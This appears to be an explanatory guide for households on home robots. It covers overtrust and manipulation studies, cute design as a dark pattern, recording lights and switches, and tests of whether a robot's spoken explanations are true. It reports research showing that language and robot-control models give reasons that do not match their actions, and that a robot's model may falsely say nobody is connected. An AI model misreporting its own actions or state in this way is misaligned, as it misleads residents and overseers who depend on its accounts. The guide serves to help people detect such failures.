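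A later Belgian project had similar results. *Security Risks of Social Robots Used to Persuade and Manipulate* (Wolfert, Deschuyteneer and colleagues, 2020) considers a scenario in which an attacker has taken over a social robot. The security company Kaspersky reports that 40% of staff at a building in Ghent opened a secure door for the robot and held it open. When the robot carried a pizza box from a well-known chain, staff readily accepted it as a delivery robot. In another test, according to Verdict, the robot got sensitive personal details from all but one participant, at about one a minute.

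People can be suspicious of robots, though. *Too good to be true* (2024) found that people rejected free gifts from a robot because they inferred bad intentions. The robot called out to passers-by, who did not know they were in a study. People may look for a motive, which would explain both results. A delivery robot has an obvious reason to come in, but when a robot gives things away for no clear reason, people suspect a bad one. If so, an ordinary, believable errand would help someone misuse a robot more than a charming appearance would.

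### Following a robot that has already failed

Overtrust means relying on a robot more than its reliability or its controllers' aims justify. The experiment with the dormitory robot tested whether people trusted a stranger's aims. *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people trusted a robot's competence after seeing it fail.

A robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side led volunteers to a conference room. For some of them, it went to the wrong room first and drove in circles. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit up in red, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. They could also have left by the marked door they had come in through.

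All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, even though half had watched it perform badly a few minutes earlier. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) gives a total of 42 volunteers and reports that several people followed the robot after an experimenter told them it had broken down. Some obeyed when it directed them towards a dark room blocked by furniture, although obvious mistakes during the emergency did make people question it.

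Booth and colleagues report that several participants cited the lit sign to explain their choice. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the researchers' concern that people kept believing in the robot's stated purpose after seeing it go wrong. A label gives the purpose someone built the robot for or painted on it. It doesn't show whether the robot can do that job, and the volunteers had recent evidence that it could not.

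Other experiments suggest that this kind of overtrust depends on the situation. Georgia Tech Research Institute says that in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. The researchers suspect that time pressure in the emergency turned the robot into an authority figure. Booth and colleagues summarise a 2015 experiment in which Salem and colleagues had a home companion robot make odd requests, such as asking people to throw away private letters or pour orange juice into a flowerpot. People were less willing to do things they could not undo.

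The volunteers may also never have been very frightened. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), a later paper from the same line of research, acknowledges that a fake emergency is hard to make convincing when people know they are in an experiment. Some may have followed the robot because they assumed the university would keep them safe. The experiment, which put 26 people in a smoky corridor, suggests that seeing a robot fail does not always make people cautious later, particularly when they are in a hurry. It does not show that residents will obey a household robot in everything.

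### Why makers want a harmless look

Makers openly say that they design friendly-looking robots partly because people won't accept a machine that frightens them. In *Humanizing the machines* (Jones, 2026), Jeff Cardenas, who runs the Texan robot maker Apptronik, says people who continue to fear robots are "not going to embrace" them. The Chinese company Fourier made its home-care robot four inches shorter than its other models after robots over 5 feet 6 inches (168 cm) intimidated people in tests. Open Forum's *The washingbot diaries* (2026) lists 1X's NEO at 168 cm, right at that limit. Fauna's Sprout, a humanoid covered in sage-green foam, is only about a metre tall and has moving eyebrows like windscreen wipers, according to The Independent's *Not ready for robots in homes?*.

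Infant-like features may do more than calm people. In 1943 the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz listed features that he believed make adults want to care for a creature: a small, round body, a large forehead, big eyes, a small nose and mouth, stubby limbs and clumsy movements. In *‘It’s So Cute I’m Gonna Die!’*, Fraade-Blanar, who runs a soft-toy company, disputes part of this theory. She points out that babies look cutest to adults between ten months and three years, after their most helpless stage. She thinks cuteness invites interaction more than care. Either response would suit a maker whose product depends on people talking to it every day.

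Cuteness also helps sell products. Fraade-Blanar writes that people make impulse purchases for things they feel responsible for, though an obvious appeal can fail. Hardly anyone bought one of her company's early toys, a cracked egg with a pink bandage.

A third commercial benefit is that people may be more patient with a machine that looks young or unfamiliar. In Mint's *House robots are coming—and they will be dangerously cute*, the law professor Ryan Calo recalls asking the creator of Paro, a therapy robot, why he had chosen a baby seal. He said that everyone knows what a baby seal is but nobody knows how one behaves. Few people can tell when a robot seal moves wrongly, so it is less likely to disappoint them than a robot cat, whose mistakes would be obvious to anyone who has owned a cat.

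People who feel warmly towards a robot may share more information with it. Critics worry most about this because the maker can gain from the data while the resident bears the risk.

### Cuteness as a deceptive pattern

A dark pattern is a design that exploits people's mental habits to steer them into something they would not otherwise choose. Cherie Lacey and Catherine Caudwell, who study design and digital media, have argued that cuteness in home robots can be a dark pattern. They outlined this argument in The Conversation in 2017, with examples including the companion robots Jibo and Kuri. Their argument depends on four premises.

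1. Makers deliberately give home robots visible weaknesses. Some have no limbs, some cannot speak and some cannot move.
2. People respond to apparent weakness by wanting to protect the robot. They treat it as a member of the family and feel that they have power over it.
3. People who feel warmly towards a device become less guarded about their privacy. Lacey and Caudwell take this from the media scholar Luke Stark.
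4. The robot is not weak in the way that matters. It has cameras, microphones and a network connection, it collects personal data, and the data can outlast the machine.

If all four are true, cuteness makes people less wary of a danger that the robot's appearance hides. Calling this a dark pattern also assumes that residents would object if they understood what was happening, because someone who knowingly trades some privacy for a charming companion has not been deceived.

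The fourth premise is the strongest, because a robot can record a conversation whether or not it has arms. The first is weaker. Lacey and Caudwell claimed in 2017 that engineers could have built a home robot able to do everything, but nine years later Figure's humanoids were still failing many simple chores. A robot without arms may simply be what the company could build at the price. However, the argument doesn't depend on the maker's motive, since a real engineering limit can produce the same misplaced sense of power.

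The evidence for the second premise is mixed. In Barrow and Moore's study, round eyes raised trust but large eyes did not. The third premise most needs a direct test. The Ghent robot was very effective at getting people to reveal personal details, but Wolfert and colleagues presented their work as a proof of concept, and people may have answered because the robot held a conversation with them, regardless of its appearance. A better experiment would give two groups robots that differ only in their shell, cute for one group and plain for the other, and count how many people in each group leave the camera on in the bedroom.

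Calo has a similar worry about the Familiar, a furry, dog-sized robot from a company co-founded by iRobot co-founder Colin Angle. The robot tilts its head when its owner smiles and nuzzles them when they seem stressed, according to Fox News' *Robot pets with AI could soon live with you*. *Dark Patterns of Cuteness*, a study of children's learning apps, lists head tilts, large eyes and childlike voices among the features that make characters seem cute. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Northeastern University, told Calo that knowing a companion is just a robot "doesn't stop us from being manipulated."

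The Familiar's maker replied that the robot sends no data to the cloud by default, asks permission before using the internet and has no advertising model that would reward holding people's attention. A household can add these claims to its list and have someone test at least the first two. If the claims are true, the head tilt is harmless in this respect, but neither the head tilt nor the fur is evidence that they are true.

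### Levels of anthropomorphic deception

Anthropomorphism is the habit of attributing human qualities to non-human things. In *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026) classify machines by how far their design encourages this habit. They distinguish what people imagine about a machine from what its design suggests through its appearance, behaviour or words.

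- Level 0: the design claims no human qualities. An ordinary round robot vacuum belongs here, even if its owner gives it a name.
- Level 1: the robot has some human features but makes clear that it is a machine, for example by saying "I am just a robot."
- Level 2: the robot talks or acts as though it had aims of its own and does not correct anyone who believes this. An exercise coach that says "I believe in you!" is an example.
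- Level 3: the robot claims emotions, desires or a lasting self.

A robot vacuum can jump from Level 0 to Level 3 just by saying "I love to vacuum!" It can return to Level 1 by adding that it is a robot and cannot really love anything. Babel and colleagues recommend Level 1 for most uses. They would allow Level 2 only for a strong reason, such as helping a child learn. They would allow Level 3 only in rare cases, such as preventing a suicide, and with consent that goes well beyond a clause in a user agreement.

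The levels matter because emotional claims can influence people. Babel and colleagues describe an experiment in which a small humanoid tried to change people's estimates of how many jelly beans were in a jar. The robot was more persuasive when it said it would be happy if they used its guess than when it said its vision system had counted the beans, even though its happiness had no bearing on the number of beans. Companions that use such appeals to keep people talking or paying are applying emotional pressure.

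The framework is a workshop draft, and its authors say it assumes well-meaning designers. It also covers only one kind of deception, so a low level doesn't mean that a robot's stated permissions are accurate. A plain vacuum that secretly sends video to a stranger is still at Level 0, while a robot that says it loves its owner may keep every recording inside the house.

When a 1X expert is steering NEO remotely, "I am just a robot" would also mislead the resident, by implying that no person is watching her. Babel and colleagues apply their framework to a study in which a hidden person operated a robot that acted as the experimenter. They put it at Level 2 because of its first-person language. The hidden person matters far more than that language to a resident who is deciding whether to get dressed.

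### Features that reduce injury

Makers have a good reply to some of this criticism. A household robot shares narrow spaces with people, so a soft, small and slow body can make it safer as well as less frightening. People may also get more help from a robot they are comfortable using, and an owner who is terrified of a robot won't use it, even if its privacy policy is honest. Shaun Macdonald, one of the Glasgow researchers, told Robohub that older people have reported feeling less lonely with social robots.

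Slow movement, a small, light body and padding make a robot physically safer, but only to a limited extent. Open Forum gives NEO's weight as 30 kg. Walking at one metre per second, it has 15 joules of kinetic energy. At half that speed it has less than 4, because the energy depends on the square of the speed. But if the same robot toppled over and its centre of mass dropped 70 cm, the fall would release about 200 joules, and walking slowly would do little to reduce that. A shorter or lighter robot would release less energy in a fall. Padding spreads the blow over more time and a larger area, but a household needs test results to know how much protection it gives.

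Some features reduce both danger and suspicion. Fourier shortened its robot because tall ones intimidated people, but a shorter robot also has less far to fall, which makes it safer for a child standing nearby. Other features show people what the robot is about to do. Boston Dynamics gave its industrial robot Atlas a flat face with a ring of light and no eyes. The company told Jones that the head's movement shows where the robot is looking and what it will do next, which could help a person step out of the way.

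Guy Hoffman, who studies human-robot interaction at Cornell University, told Jones that robots should be approachable in the way a lift is, and don't need to be cute. He called a faceless robot the most "honest" design. He is right that such a robot does less to suggest it has feelings, but it can still record a bedroom, and a dishonest maker can build one just as easily.

| Feature | What it can prevent | What it does not prevent |
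|---|---|---|
| Foam padding | Some injuries in a collision | Recording, or a stranger taking control |
| Lower height and weight | Some of the harm from a fall | Entering a closed room |
| Slow movement | Hard impacts while walking | Injury when the robot falls |
| A head that turns before the robot moves | Some surprise collisions | Watching through another camera |
| Round eyes, a head tilt or a gentle voice | Nothing physical | Any breach of permission |
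| A uniform or company logo | Nothing physical | Use by an impostor |

### Why a friendly face may be no evidence

If honest and dishonest makers are equally likely to give their robots friendly faces, a resident learns nothing about a maker's honesty from the face. Suppose, for illustration, that 900 of every 1,000 home robots come from makers that describe their robots' permissions honestly, 100 come from makers that do not, and 80% of each group have friendly faces. Then 720 of the 800 robots with friendly faces come from honest makers, as do 180 of the 200 plain ones. Both shares are 90%, the same as for all 1,000 robots.

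The result would change if dishonest makers used friendly faces less often. If only 40% of their robots had one, there would be 40 friendly robots from dishonest makers, and about 95% of friendly robots would come from honest makers. But there is little reason to expect dishonest makers to use friendly faces less, because round eyes cost them no more than they cost honest makers. Dishonest makers might even use friendly faces more. If 96% of their robots had one, only about 88% of friendly robots would come from honest makers, and a friendly face would be slight evidence against honesty.

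Nobody has counted these makers, so the ratio is unknown, but it is probably close to 1 because companies of every kind want people to buy their robots. A feature is strong evidence only when it is difficult or expensive to provide without keeping the promise.

A uniform can be somewhat better evidence. If every genuine delivery robot carries a logo and only half of impostors copy it, seeing the logo doubles the odds that the robot is genuine. The logo adds no evidence when someone has planned the deception, as Booth and colleagues had. A resident who expects a cleaning robot at ten o'clock should therefore check the booking through contact details she already has, not a number printed on the robot.

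### Before the robot arrives

It is best to write down the robot's permissions before meeting it, when its appearance and manner can't yet influence the decision and no technician is there to make refusing awkward. If a resident later wants to relax a rule, she should write down the new fact that justifies the change. Finding the robot sweet is not a good reason, but a record of it staying out of the bedroom on 20 visits while the door was open is a limited one.

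When the robot arrives, each person in the household can name a feature they find reassuring and ask what it prevents. Sprout's foam might prevent a bruise, but its eyebrows don't prevent anything, and neither feature limits who can control the robot. The Independent reports that Fauna's employees and a visiting journalist piloted it, using a game controller, a phone app and a virtual-reality headset. A family can enjoy the eyebrows and still require every pilot to ask before steering the robot into a bedroom.

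## Checking the lights, shutters and switches

Many devices with cameras have a light that should come on when they record or when someone connects to them. This light is an indicator, which is any light, sound or message that signals the robot's state. An interlock physically prevents an action, as a shutter over the lens or a switch that cuts power to the microphone does. A resident may find an unlit indicator as reassuring as a closed shutter, but someone can still film her if the light is wrong. With an opaque shutter closed, the camera records only darkness, whoever controls the robot.

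An indicator can fail because it shows the wrong state or because nobody notices it. A household needs to check for both problems, since fixing one does not fix the other. Better wiring, for example, can make a light accurate, but a resident with her back to the robot still won't see it.

### Three ways to wire a recording light

Suppose a robot has one camera with a small light beside it. In the simplest design, software on the robot's main computer sends one command to start the camera and another to turn on the light, and nothing physical links the camera to the light. A bug, an update or an intruder can therefore start the camera without turning on the light.

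In a second design, a chip in the camera module controls the light through its own built-in program, called firmware. The chip turns on the light whenever the camera sends images, and the main computer has no command that controls the light alone. To use the camera with the light off, an intruder who has taken over the main computer must also change or trick the firmware. This is harder but sometimes possible, and researchers once showed that software could run a laptop's camera while its light stayed off.

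In the third design, the light shares the camera's power line. Software can switch the line on or off, but it cannot power the camera without also powering the light. If the light is dark, the camera has no power, unless the light has burnt out or someone has disconnected or covered it. The circuit should also keep the light on for a few seconds after each use, because a single photograph may otherwise light it too briefly for anyone to notice.

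| What drives the light | What could leave it dark while the camera runs | What a lit light proves |
|---|---|---|
| Main software | A bug, an update or an intruder in the main computer | The software has turned on the light |
| Separate firmware | Faulty or altered firmware, or a broken light | The firmware has turned on the light, normally because the camera is sending images |
| The camera's power line | A broken, disconnected or covered light | The camera has power |

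A light on the camera's power line is the most reliable signal, but it doesn't show whether anyone is watching or where the pictures go. If a robot finds its way by camera, the light will stay on throughout a chore. *Designing Robots for Families* (Xu, Michaelis and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that took pictures around the home to decide when to remind children about homework or bedtime. A small program first looked for people or objects in each picture, and the system sent the picture to an AI model in the cloud only if it seemed relevant. A light on the camera's power line would have looked the same whether or not a picture went to the cloud.

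A light that shows when a remote operator is connected has to be controlled by a program somewhere in the robot, because the camera's power line carries no information about network connections. A careful maker could send all of the operator's video through a separate chip that also controls the light, so that taking over the main computer would not be enough to hide a session.

### What NEO's ear lights report

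NEO has a ring of light on each side of its head. 1X's *Introducing NEO Gamma* (2025) presented these "Emotive Ear Rings" on an earlier version of the robot as a way to improve communication, with "real-time visual feedback". For the version now on sale, 1X writes that the rings show NEO's "state and status (battery, attention, etc.)". Neither that description nor 1X's longer account of the rings on NEO Gamma mentions a remote operator.

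The claim about remote operators comes from press reports. Boing Boing, drawing on Fast Company, reported in October 2025 that the ring changes from white to blue during a remote session, and that this is the only visual cue. YugaTech attributes the colour change to 1X. The reports agree that the colour changes, but they differ on what triggers the change:

- BGR writes that the ears turn blue when an operator has permission to take over. The signal could then appear before anyone has connected.
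- SMARTmania writes that they glow in a different colour for as long as the expert is connected. This would include an expert who watches without moving the robot.
- YugaTech writes that they change when someone is piloting the robot remotely. Taken literally, this would leave out an expert who is only watching.

The reporters may have worded the same fact differently. But the difference matters to a resident, because an expert supervising NEO may watch for several minutes before touching the controls. A resident who is getting dressed needs a signal that starts as soon as the expert can see her.

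It is also unclear whether the signal covers an owner who pilots NEO remotely or uses 1X's app to "monitor NEO". YugaTech's wording would include an owner piloting the robot, but SMARTmania mentions only experts. If the ears stay white while an owner looks through the cameras from work, his wife will not know from the light that he is checking on her.

1X's product description and launch announcement do not explain how the rings are wired. The rings also show battery level and attention, so a program must choose what they display, and they cannot be a simple light on the camera's power line. That program could run on NEO's main computer, where an intruder might change it, or on a better-protected chip. A buyer should ask 1X where the program runs, whether an update can change the signal, and whether a session can start if the rings are broken.

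Until 1X answers, a resident can still learn something from white ears. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ears are white 99% of the time when nobody is connected and 2% of the time during an ordinary expert session. White ears are then about 50 times as likely when nobody is connected, which is strong evidence against a session that a flatmate booked and forgot to mention. But an intruder who controls the lights might keep them white 90% of the time. White ears would then be only 1.1 times as likely with nobody connected as with the intruder connected, so they provide almost no evidence against an intrusion.

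### Whether people notice a recording light

An accurate indicator light can also go unnoticed. In a 2015 laboratory study of webcam lights, Rebecca Portnoff and colleagues found that many people did not notice the light even while using the computer. Research on camera glasses has raised the same problem for bystanders, who may be looking elsewhere and may never have used the device.

*Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 525 people in China about camera glasses, cites earlier research on a Ray-Ban model whose small white light could not be seen in bright surroundings and meant nothing to people who did not know the product. A guest who sees blue ears on NEO could also misunderstand the signal. She may think the robot is charging or listening to her, since 1X also uses the rings to show battery and attention.

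The survey measured what people wanted and did not test whether they noticed a light. Bystanders wanted more control over data sharing, and more chance to consent beforehand, than wearers were willing to give them. In sensitive settings, 65% to 90% of bystanders said they would take steps to protect themselves. People who live with a robot's owner are in a similar position, and they can protect themselves from a session only if they know it has started.

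*Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality* (Bukhari, Sajid and colleagues, 2025) looked at people who temporarily can't notice a signal, for example because they are reading or wearing headphones. Extended reality covers headsets and glasses that add digital images to a person's view or replace it. Eight people who knew the field worked in pairs to design five new indicators. Seven students then read descriptions of the indicators and rated how useful each would be in eight situations, such as filling in a form at a bank while the person beside them recorded.

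The students rated purely visual signals poorly when the bystander was distracted, even though these designs used a large screen across the front of the headset instead of a small light. In private situations, they preferred signals that also used sound or a phone notification. This evidence is weak because the researchers recruited only seven of the 28 participants they had calculated they needed, and those seven never saw a working device. Households can still reasonably expect a distracted person to miss a light, and they can measure how often that happens with their own robot.

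Suppose a resident notices NEO's ears turn blue in 40% of the sessions when an expert connects, and misses the signal in the other 60%. Over three independent sessions, her chance of missing all three is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, or about 22%. She has a 78% chance of noticing at least one, but on average she will miss 1.8 of the three. Seeing the ears turn blue only once is therefore poor evidence that there has been only one session.

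The sessions may not be independent. If an expert always connects to the robot at six o'clock, while the resident is cooking with her back to it, she may miss the light every time. In the extreme case, 40% of residents can always see the light and 60% never can. The chance that a resident misses it in all three sessions is then 60%, although the average rate of noticing is still 40%.

### Light and speech together

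A spoken announcement can reach someone who is looking the other way. If the resident misses the light 60% of the time and, independently, misses the announcement 30% of the time, the chance that she misses both is 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%. Over three sessions, the chance of missing every signal falls from about 22% with the light alone to about 0.6% with both. The real improvement would be smaller, because someone who is asleep, or wearing headphones in another room, will miss both.

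Spoken announcements and lights can also each reach people the other misses. Someone who comes home ten minutes after the opening announcement can still see a light that stays on throughout the session. The robot's microphones can pick up a conversation around a corner, where people cannot see the light, so the robot could repeat the announcement whenever the operator takes it into another room. A useful announcement would be short and specific, such as "A person at 1X can now see and hear this room."

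A second signal is more important for older people. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2026) note in *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* that older people may have impaired sight or hearing, and that noise in private homes makes sound alerts less reliable. A resident with poor eyesight may see that NEO's ears are glowing but be unable to tell white from blue, and one with poor hearing may miss the announcement. The chapter also recommends visible indicators of what the robot is sensing and who can access the data. NEO's reported colour change would provide only some of this information. It would show that a person was connected, but not whether she was listening or keeping a recording.

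Wang and colleagues found a trade-off between making people aware of recording and disrupting what they are doing. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues warn that care staff may disable a system whose alerts interrupt their work. A robot that announced every use of its camera would speak so often that the household would soon mute it. It makes more sense for the robot to announce only rare events that change who can see the room, such as an expert connecting, and to show routine camera use with a light. But an intruder who can keep the ears white may also be able to suppress these announcements.

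### Controls that residents can see or feel

Smart-home researchers use the term tangible privacy for controls that people can see or touch, such as a shutter or a switch. A related term, perceptible assurance, describes controls that let people tell with their own senses that a sensor is off. According to Bukhari and colleagues, Koelle and colleagues found that people strongly preferred camera shutters to status lights because seeing the covered lens made them more confident that the camera was not capturing video. That preference is well founded if the shutter can only be moved by hand.

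A motorised shutter gives less protection than a manual one because software controls it. Wang and colleagues describe PrivacEye, a research system that uses the eye movements of a person wearing a camera to detect private situations and closes a mechanical shutter over the lens. The closed shutter blocks the view completely, but the software can misclassify a situation or open the shutter again. A resident can therefore trust a motorised shutter only while she can see that it is closed.

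Buttons need the same scrutiny. After planning sessions with ten families, Xu and colleagues added a privacy-mode button to their robot's screen and left the robot in eight of the homes for four days. A button on the robot is useful because children and guests can reach it without the owner's phone. But a touchscreen button works through software, and unless pressing it also cuts the power or closes a cover, users have only an icon to indicate that privacy mode is on.

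The strongest protection is a microphone that the resident can unplug and put in a drawer. The next best is a switch that cuts power to every microphone. This is harder to arrange on NEO than on a smart speaker because 1X lists four microphones, and the robot could still pick up sound if the switch missed one. The published specifications include neither a microphone switch nor a camera shutter, so a buyer should ask whether NEO has them. Tau could make its promise about disabled microphones much easier to check by removing the microphones.

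Some familiar barriers are weaker against robots with hands. A closed door keeps a robot vacuum out of a bedroom, but NEO is supposed to be able to open doors. The door works as an interlock against NEO only if a resident locks it and keeps the key away from the robot. A cloth over NEO's head blocks the cameras only until somebody uses the robot's hands to pull it off. For the same reason, a good power switch is one the robot cannot reach or operate.

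A real power switch disconnects the battery from everything that can sense or transmit. Standby is different, because the robot may keep a radio or microphone powered so that it can respond to the app or a voice. NEO charges itself and can run for about four hours on its battery, so unplugging the charger does not turn it off. Switching off the home Wi-Fi may not disconnect it from the internet, because it also has 5G.

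Interlocks limit what the robot can do. A robot with covered cameras cannot clean the kitchen, and a switched-off robot cannot help a resident who has fallen. The household should therefore use interlocks at set times, such as while someone is bathing, and rely on the light and announcements during chores. A resident who depends on the robot for help needs another way to call someone before anybody switches it off.

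### A test of the signals and switches

A household can try all this in an afternoon with two people, a phone that records video and one booked remote session. If the light works in all ten test sessions, it could still fail in up to about 26% of sessions (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The household can test only the sessions it knows about, so a perfect record does not rule out an intruder who hides the signal.

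1. **Learn the normal colours.** Film the ears while the robot is idle, charging and answering a question. Without this record, a resident may mistake a battery warning for a remote operator, or the reverse.

2. **Time a known session.** Film the ears from before the owner admits the expert until after the session ends. Ask the expert beforehand to connect and keep the robot still for one minute. During that minute, hold a card with a number on it in front of the cameras, then put it away. If the expert can report the number but the ears stayed white, the signal does not cover watching. End the session from the app, which BGR reports an owner can do at any time, and note how long the ears take to change back.

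3. **Map where people can see the signal.** While the session is running, one person stays near the robot and the other checks the view from the bed, the sofa, the cooker and the hallway. Stand in front of the robot, behind it and on both sides. Repeat the check in bright daylight and without glasses. Mark any place where the robot can see or hear a person who cannot see its ears.

4. **Repeat with the owner's own access.** The owner connects from outside the home, first only to monitor the robot and then to pilot it. The people inside record whether the ears change each time. This shows whether the light also protects residents from the account holder.

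5. **Cover the cameras.** Do this while the robot is sitting or on its charger, because a walking robot may need its cameras to avoid a fall. Cover both lenses, check that the picture in the app goes dark, and ask the robot to name an object that it has not seen before. If it names the object correctly several times with different objects, it probably has another way to see. Then give it a spoken order. If it responds, the cover has not affected the microphones.

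6. **Switch off the microphones, if there is a switch.** Give the same spoken order from the front, the back and both sides. A response proves that at least one microphone still works. Silence proves little, because the software could be ignoring speech that the microphones still pick up, so ask the maker or a repairer whether the switch cuts the power.

7. **Switch off the power.** Follow the manual and make sure the robot cannot topple over when its motors stop. Then speak to it, press its buttons and try to wake it from the app. If the app can wake it, the robot was only in standby, and anyone who wants privacy from it should put it behind a locked door.

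## Questioning the robot and testing what it does

Testing the lights, shutters and switches shows a resident how some parts of the robot behave, but not why it came into her bedroom or whether it will stop tomorrow when her mother tells it to. The quickest way to find out is to ask the robot, and sometimes the answer helps. But to check a promise about what the robot will or won't do, she usually learns more by giving the robot a harmless chance to break it.

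### What the speaking model can know

A household robot usually talks using a language model, which builds each answer from its training, its instructions and whatever text or images the rest of the robot sends it. If the navigation software sends it the robot's position, the model can correctly answer "Which room are you in?" If no program tells it that an operator has connected, it can still answer "Nobody else is connected," because that is a likely reply to the question. Similarly, when a companion robot talks through ChatGPT, ChatGPT can't see how the robot's maker stores recordings. If asked about this, it can only repeat what the maker has written into its instructions or make something up.

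| What the robot says | What the speaking model would need | What a resident can check |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm going to the kitchen." | The current plan | Where the robot goes |
| "I stayed out of the bedroom today." | A record of the robot's movements | Video from a phone left facing the bedroom door |
| "Your husband allowed this." | The permission settings and the log | The log, and her husband's own answer |
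| "Nobody is watching through my cameras." | Live information about connections | The session light, within its limits |
| "Nobody trains AI on your videos." | The maker's data practices | Nothing at home |

A model with the right records can still give the wrong explanation. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a language model may give a coherent reason for a choice without identifying what produced the choice. People often can't tell the difference. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two studies in which people found a model's explanation persuasive even when its answer was wrong. A resident should therefore give little weight to how sensible the robot's explanation sounds.

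Explanations can still be useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether other models could better predict a language model's behavior after reading its explanations of its own answers. For the best models, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the predictions that had been wrong without them, but the rest stayed wrong. These models only had to produce text, while a robot also has to turn its words into movement.

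### Whether stated reasoning matches movement

Many new robots run on a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Some of these models first write a few sentences of reasoning, such as "The cup is in the gripper, so I will put it on the shelf." An app could show the household that text as the reason for the movement. Since 2025, several research groups have tested whether the text and the movement agree.

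In the test closest to housework, *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied DeepThinkVLA, a model that controlled a simulated robot arm handling household objects. Whenever the model wrote that it would grasp or release something, they measured how the gripper's fingers moved over the next ten steps. The fingers moved as stated in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and moved no more than 2 mm in 76.1%.

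Some of that 76.1% may have a harmless explanation, since an arm may need more than ten steps to reach an object before grasping it. The reversals are harder to explain. When the model wrote that it would release an object, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened. The text was a very poor guide to what the arm would do next, even though the arm did its tasks well. It completed 86 of 100 tasks using its own reasoning, 90 when Karnik and colleagues replaced that reasoning with gibberish, and 91 with no reasoning, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

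Results for driving models are more mixed. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) compared models' written statements that they would go left or right with where their planned paths ended. The statement and the path agreed in 187 of 202 scenes (93%) for AutoVLA, but in only 71 of 155 (46%) for Alpamayo-1.5 and 59 of 121 (49%) for Alpamayo-R1, about the rate expected by chance. The comparison may be a little unfair to the Alpamayo models, because a car that moves slightly left on a road bending right can still end up on the right.

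Alpamayo-1.5 did better on braking. When Karnik and colleagues corrected its reasoning as it was being generated, statements that it would brake became more than twice as common, and the simulated car slowed down more after them. In 300 difficult scenes, the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. So a model's words can be nearly useless for one kind of movement even when they are useful for another.

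Even when a robot's words match its movements, the words may not have caused them. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared three driving models in *VLADriveBench* and found that ORION's reasoning matched its actions best but had no causal effect on them. Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning matched its actions less well but strongly affected them. Manalu and colleagues found much the same split. Changing the meaning of the text hardly changed the paths that AutoVLA and ORION planned, while deleting the text or replacing it with filler changed them more.

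In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test. An AI judge checked five links in each driving decision, including whether the description fitted the scene and whether the planned path fitted the stated reason. On about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, all five links held in 25.0% to 61.4% of cases, depending on the model's training.

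They then edited dangers such as a fire or a falling cyclist into 66 scenes. The reasoning and the path both responded properly in only three to five scenes (4.5% to 7.6%). In one scene, a model wrote that it needed to slow down and then sped up. The models had never trained on AI-generated images, which may have made this test unusually hard. Still, the result suggests that a robot whose words match its movements on ordinary days may be less consistent in an emergency.

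A robot's mistakes often come from its movements rather than its plan. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a model's written plans for familiar simulated tasks were always correct, and that most failures came from movements that didn't follow the plan. In one example, the model planned to pick up the soup, but the arm picked up the cream cheese. To fix this, they generated several candidate movements, simulated each one and carried out one whose result matched the plan. This improved success by up to 15% over earlier methods on new combinations of tasks.

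*Fast ECoT* (2025) reports that a model's reasoning generally had less influence on its movement when it reasoned and acted at the same time. Figure's Helix 02 also has a slow layer that reasons while faster layers control movement, so it would be worth testing for the same problem.

None of these studies tested a robot in someone's home, and the models differ too much for any of the percentages to apply to NEO or a robot vacuum. But a household can use the same method. Suppose the robot says it stays out of the study because the owner closed that room, when the real cause is a raised threshold that it can't cross. Both explanations fit its behaviour, but the owner can test them by laying a ramp over the threshold and seeing whether the robot goes in.

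The resident can test the robot's explanation by changing only the reason it gave. If the robot said it stopped because the study was closed in the app, she reopens the study and asks for the same errand again. If the robot still stops at the door, its explanation was wrong or incomplete. Manalu and colleagues ran a similar test on driving models by erasing from the camera images the object that a model had given as its reason. The models stopped mentioning the object, but their planned paths did not always follow the new reasoning.

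### Questions with checkable answers

A good question has an answer that the resident can find out without the robot. "Which rooms have you entered since noon?" is one, if she has left a phone filming the hallway. She should write down the robot's answer before looking at the video, and count the misses as carefully as the hits. A few kinds of question are particularly useful:

- **Questions she already knows the answer to.** In a home with six rooms, a robot that guesses at random will correctly name the last room it visited one time in six. If she sends it to rooms chosen by dice, it will guess five in a row correctly only about once in 7,800 attempts. Five correct answers are therefore good evidence that the speaking model receives a record of the robot's movements.
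- **Questions about the future.** "What will you do when I leave the room?" produces a prediction that she can compare with a video. A reason that the robot gives afterwards can fit whatever happened.
- **Questions with a false premise.** She might ask, "Why did I let you into the study this morning?" when she did no such thing. If the robot supplies a reason, it is inventing explanations without checking a record.
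- **Questions about the source.** If the robot says that the owner gave permission, she can ask when and how, and then look for that entry in the log.

Another resident should ask the same questions in different words on another day, because a language model's answer can change with the wording. A good score applies only to the kind of question asked, so a robot that answers accurately about rooms may still be wrong about who is connected to it.

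### What the robot's path reveals

A resident can also learn from how the robot moves. Roboticists call a movement predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can work it out early. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026) credits the formal distinction to the roboticist Anca Dragan and her colleagues, who developed it from 2013.

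*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the example of an arm reaching for one of two objects that are close together. A straight reach is efficient and therefore predictable, but for most of the way the arm could be heading for either object. An early curve away from the wrong object takes longer but reveals the goal sooner.

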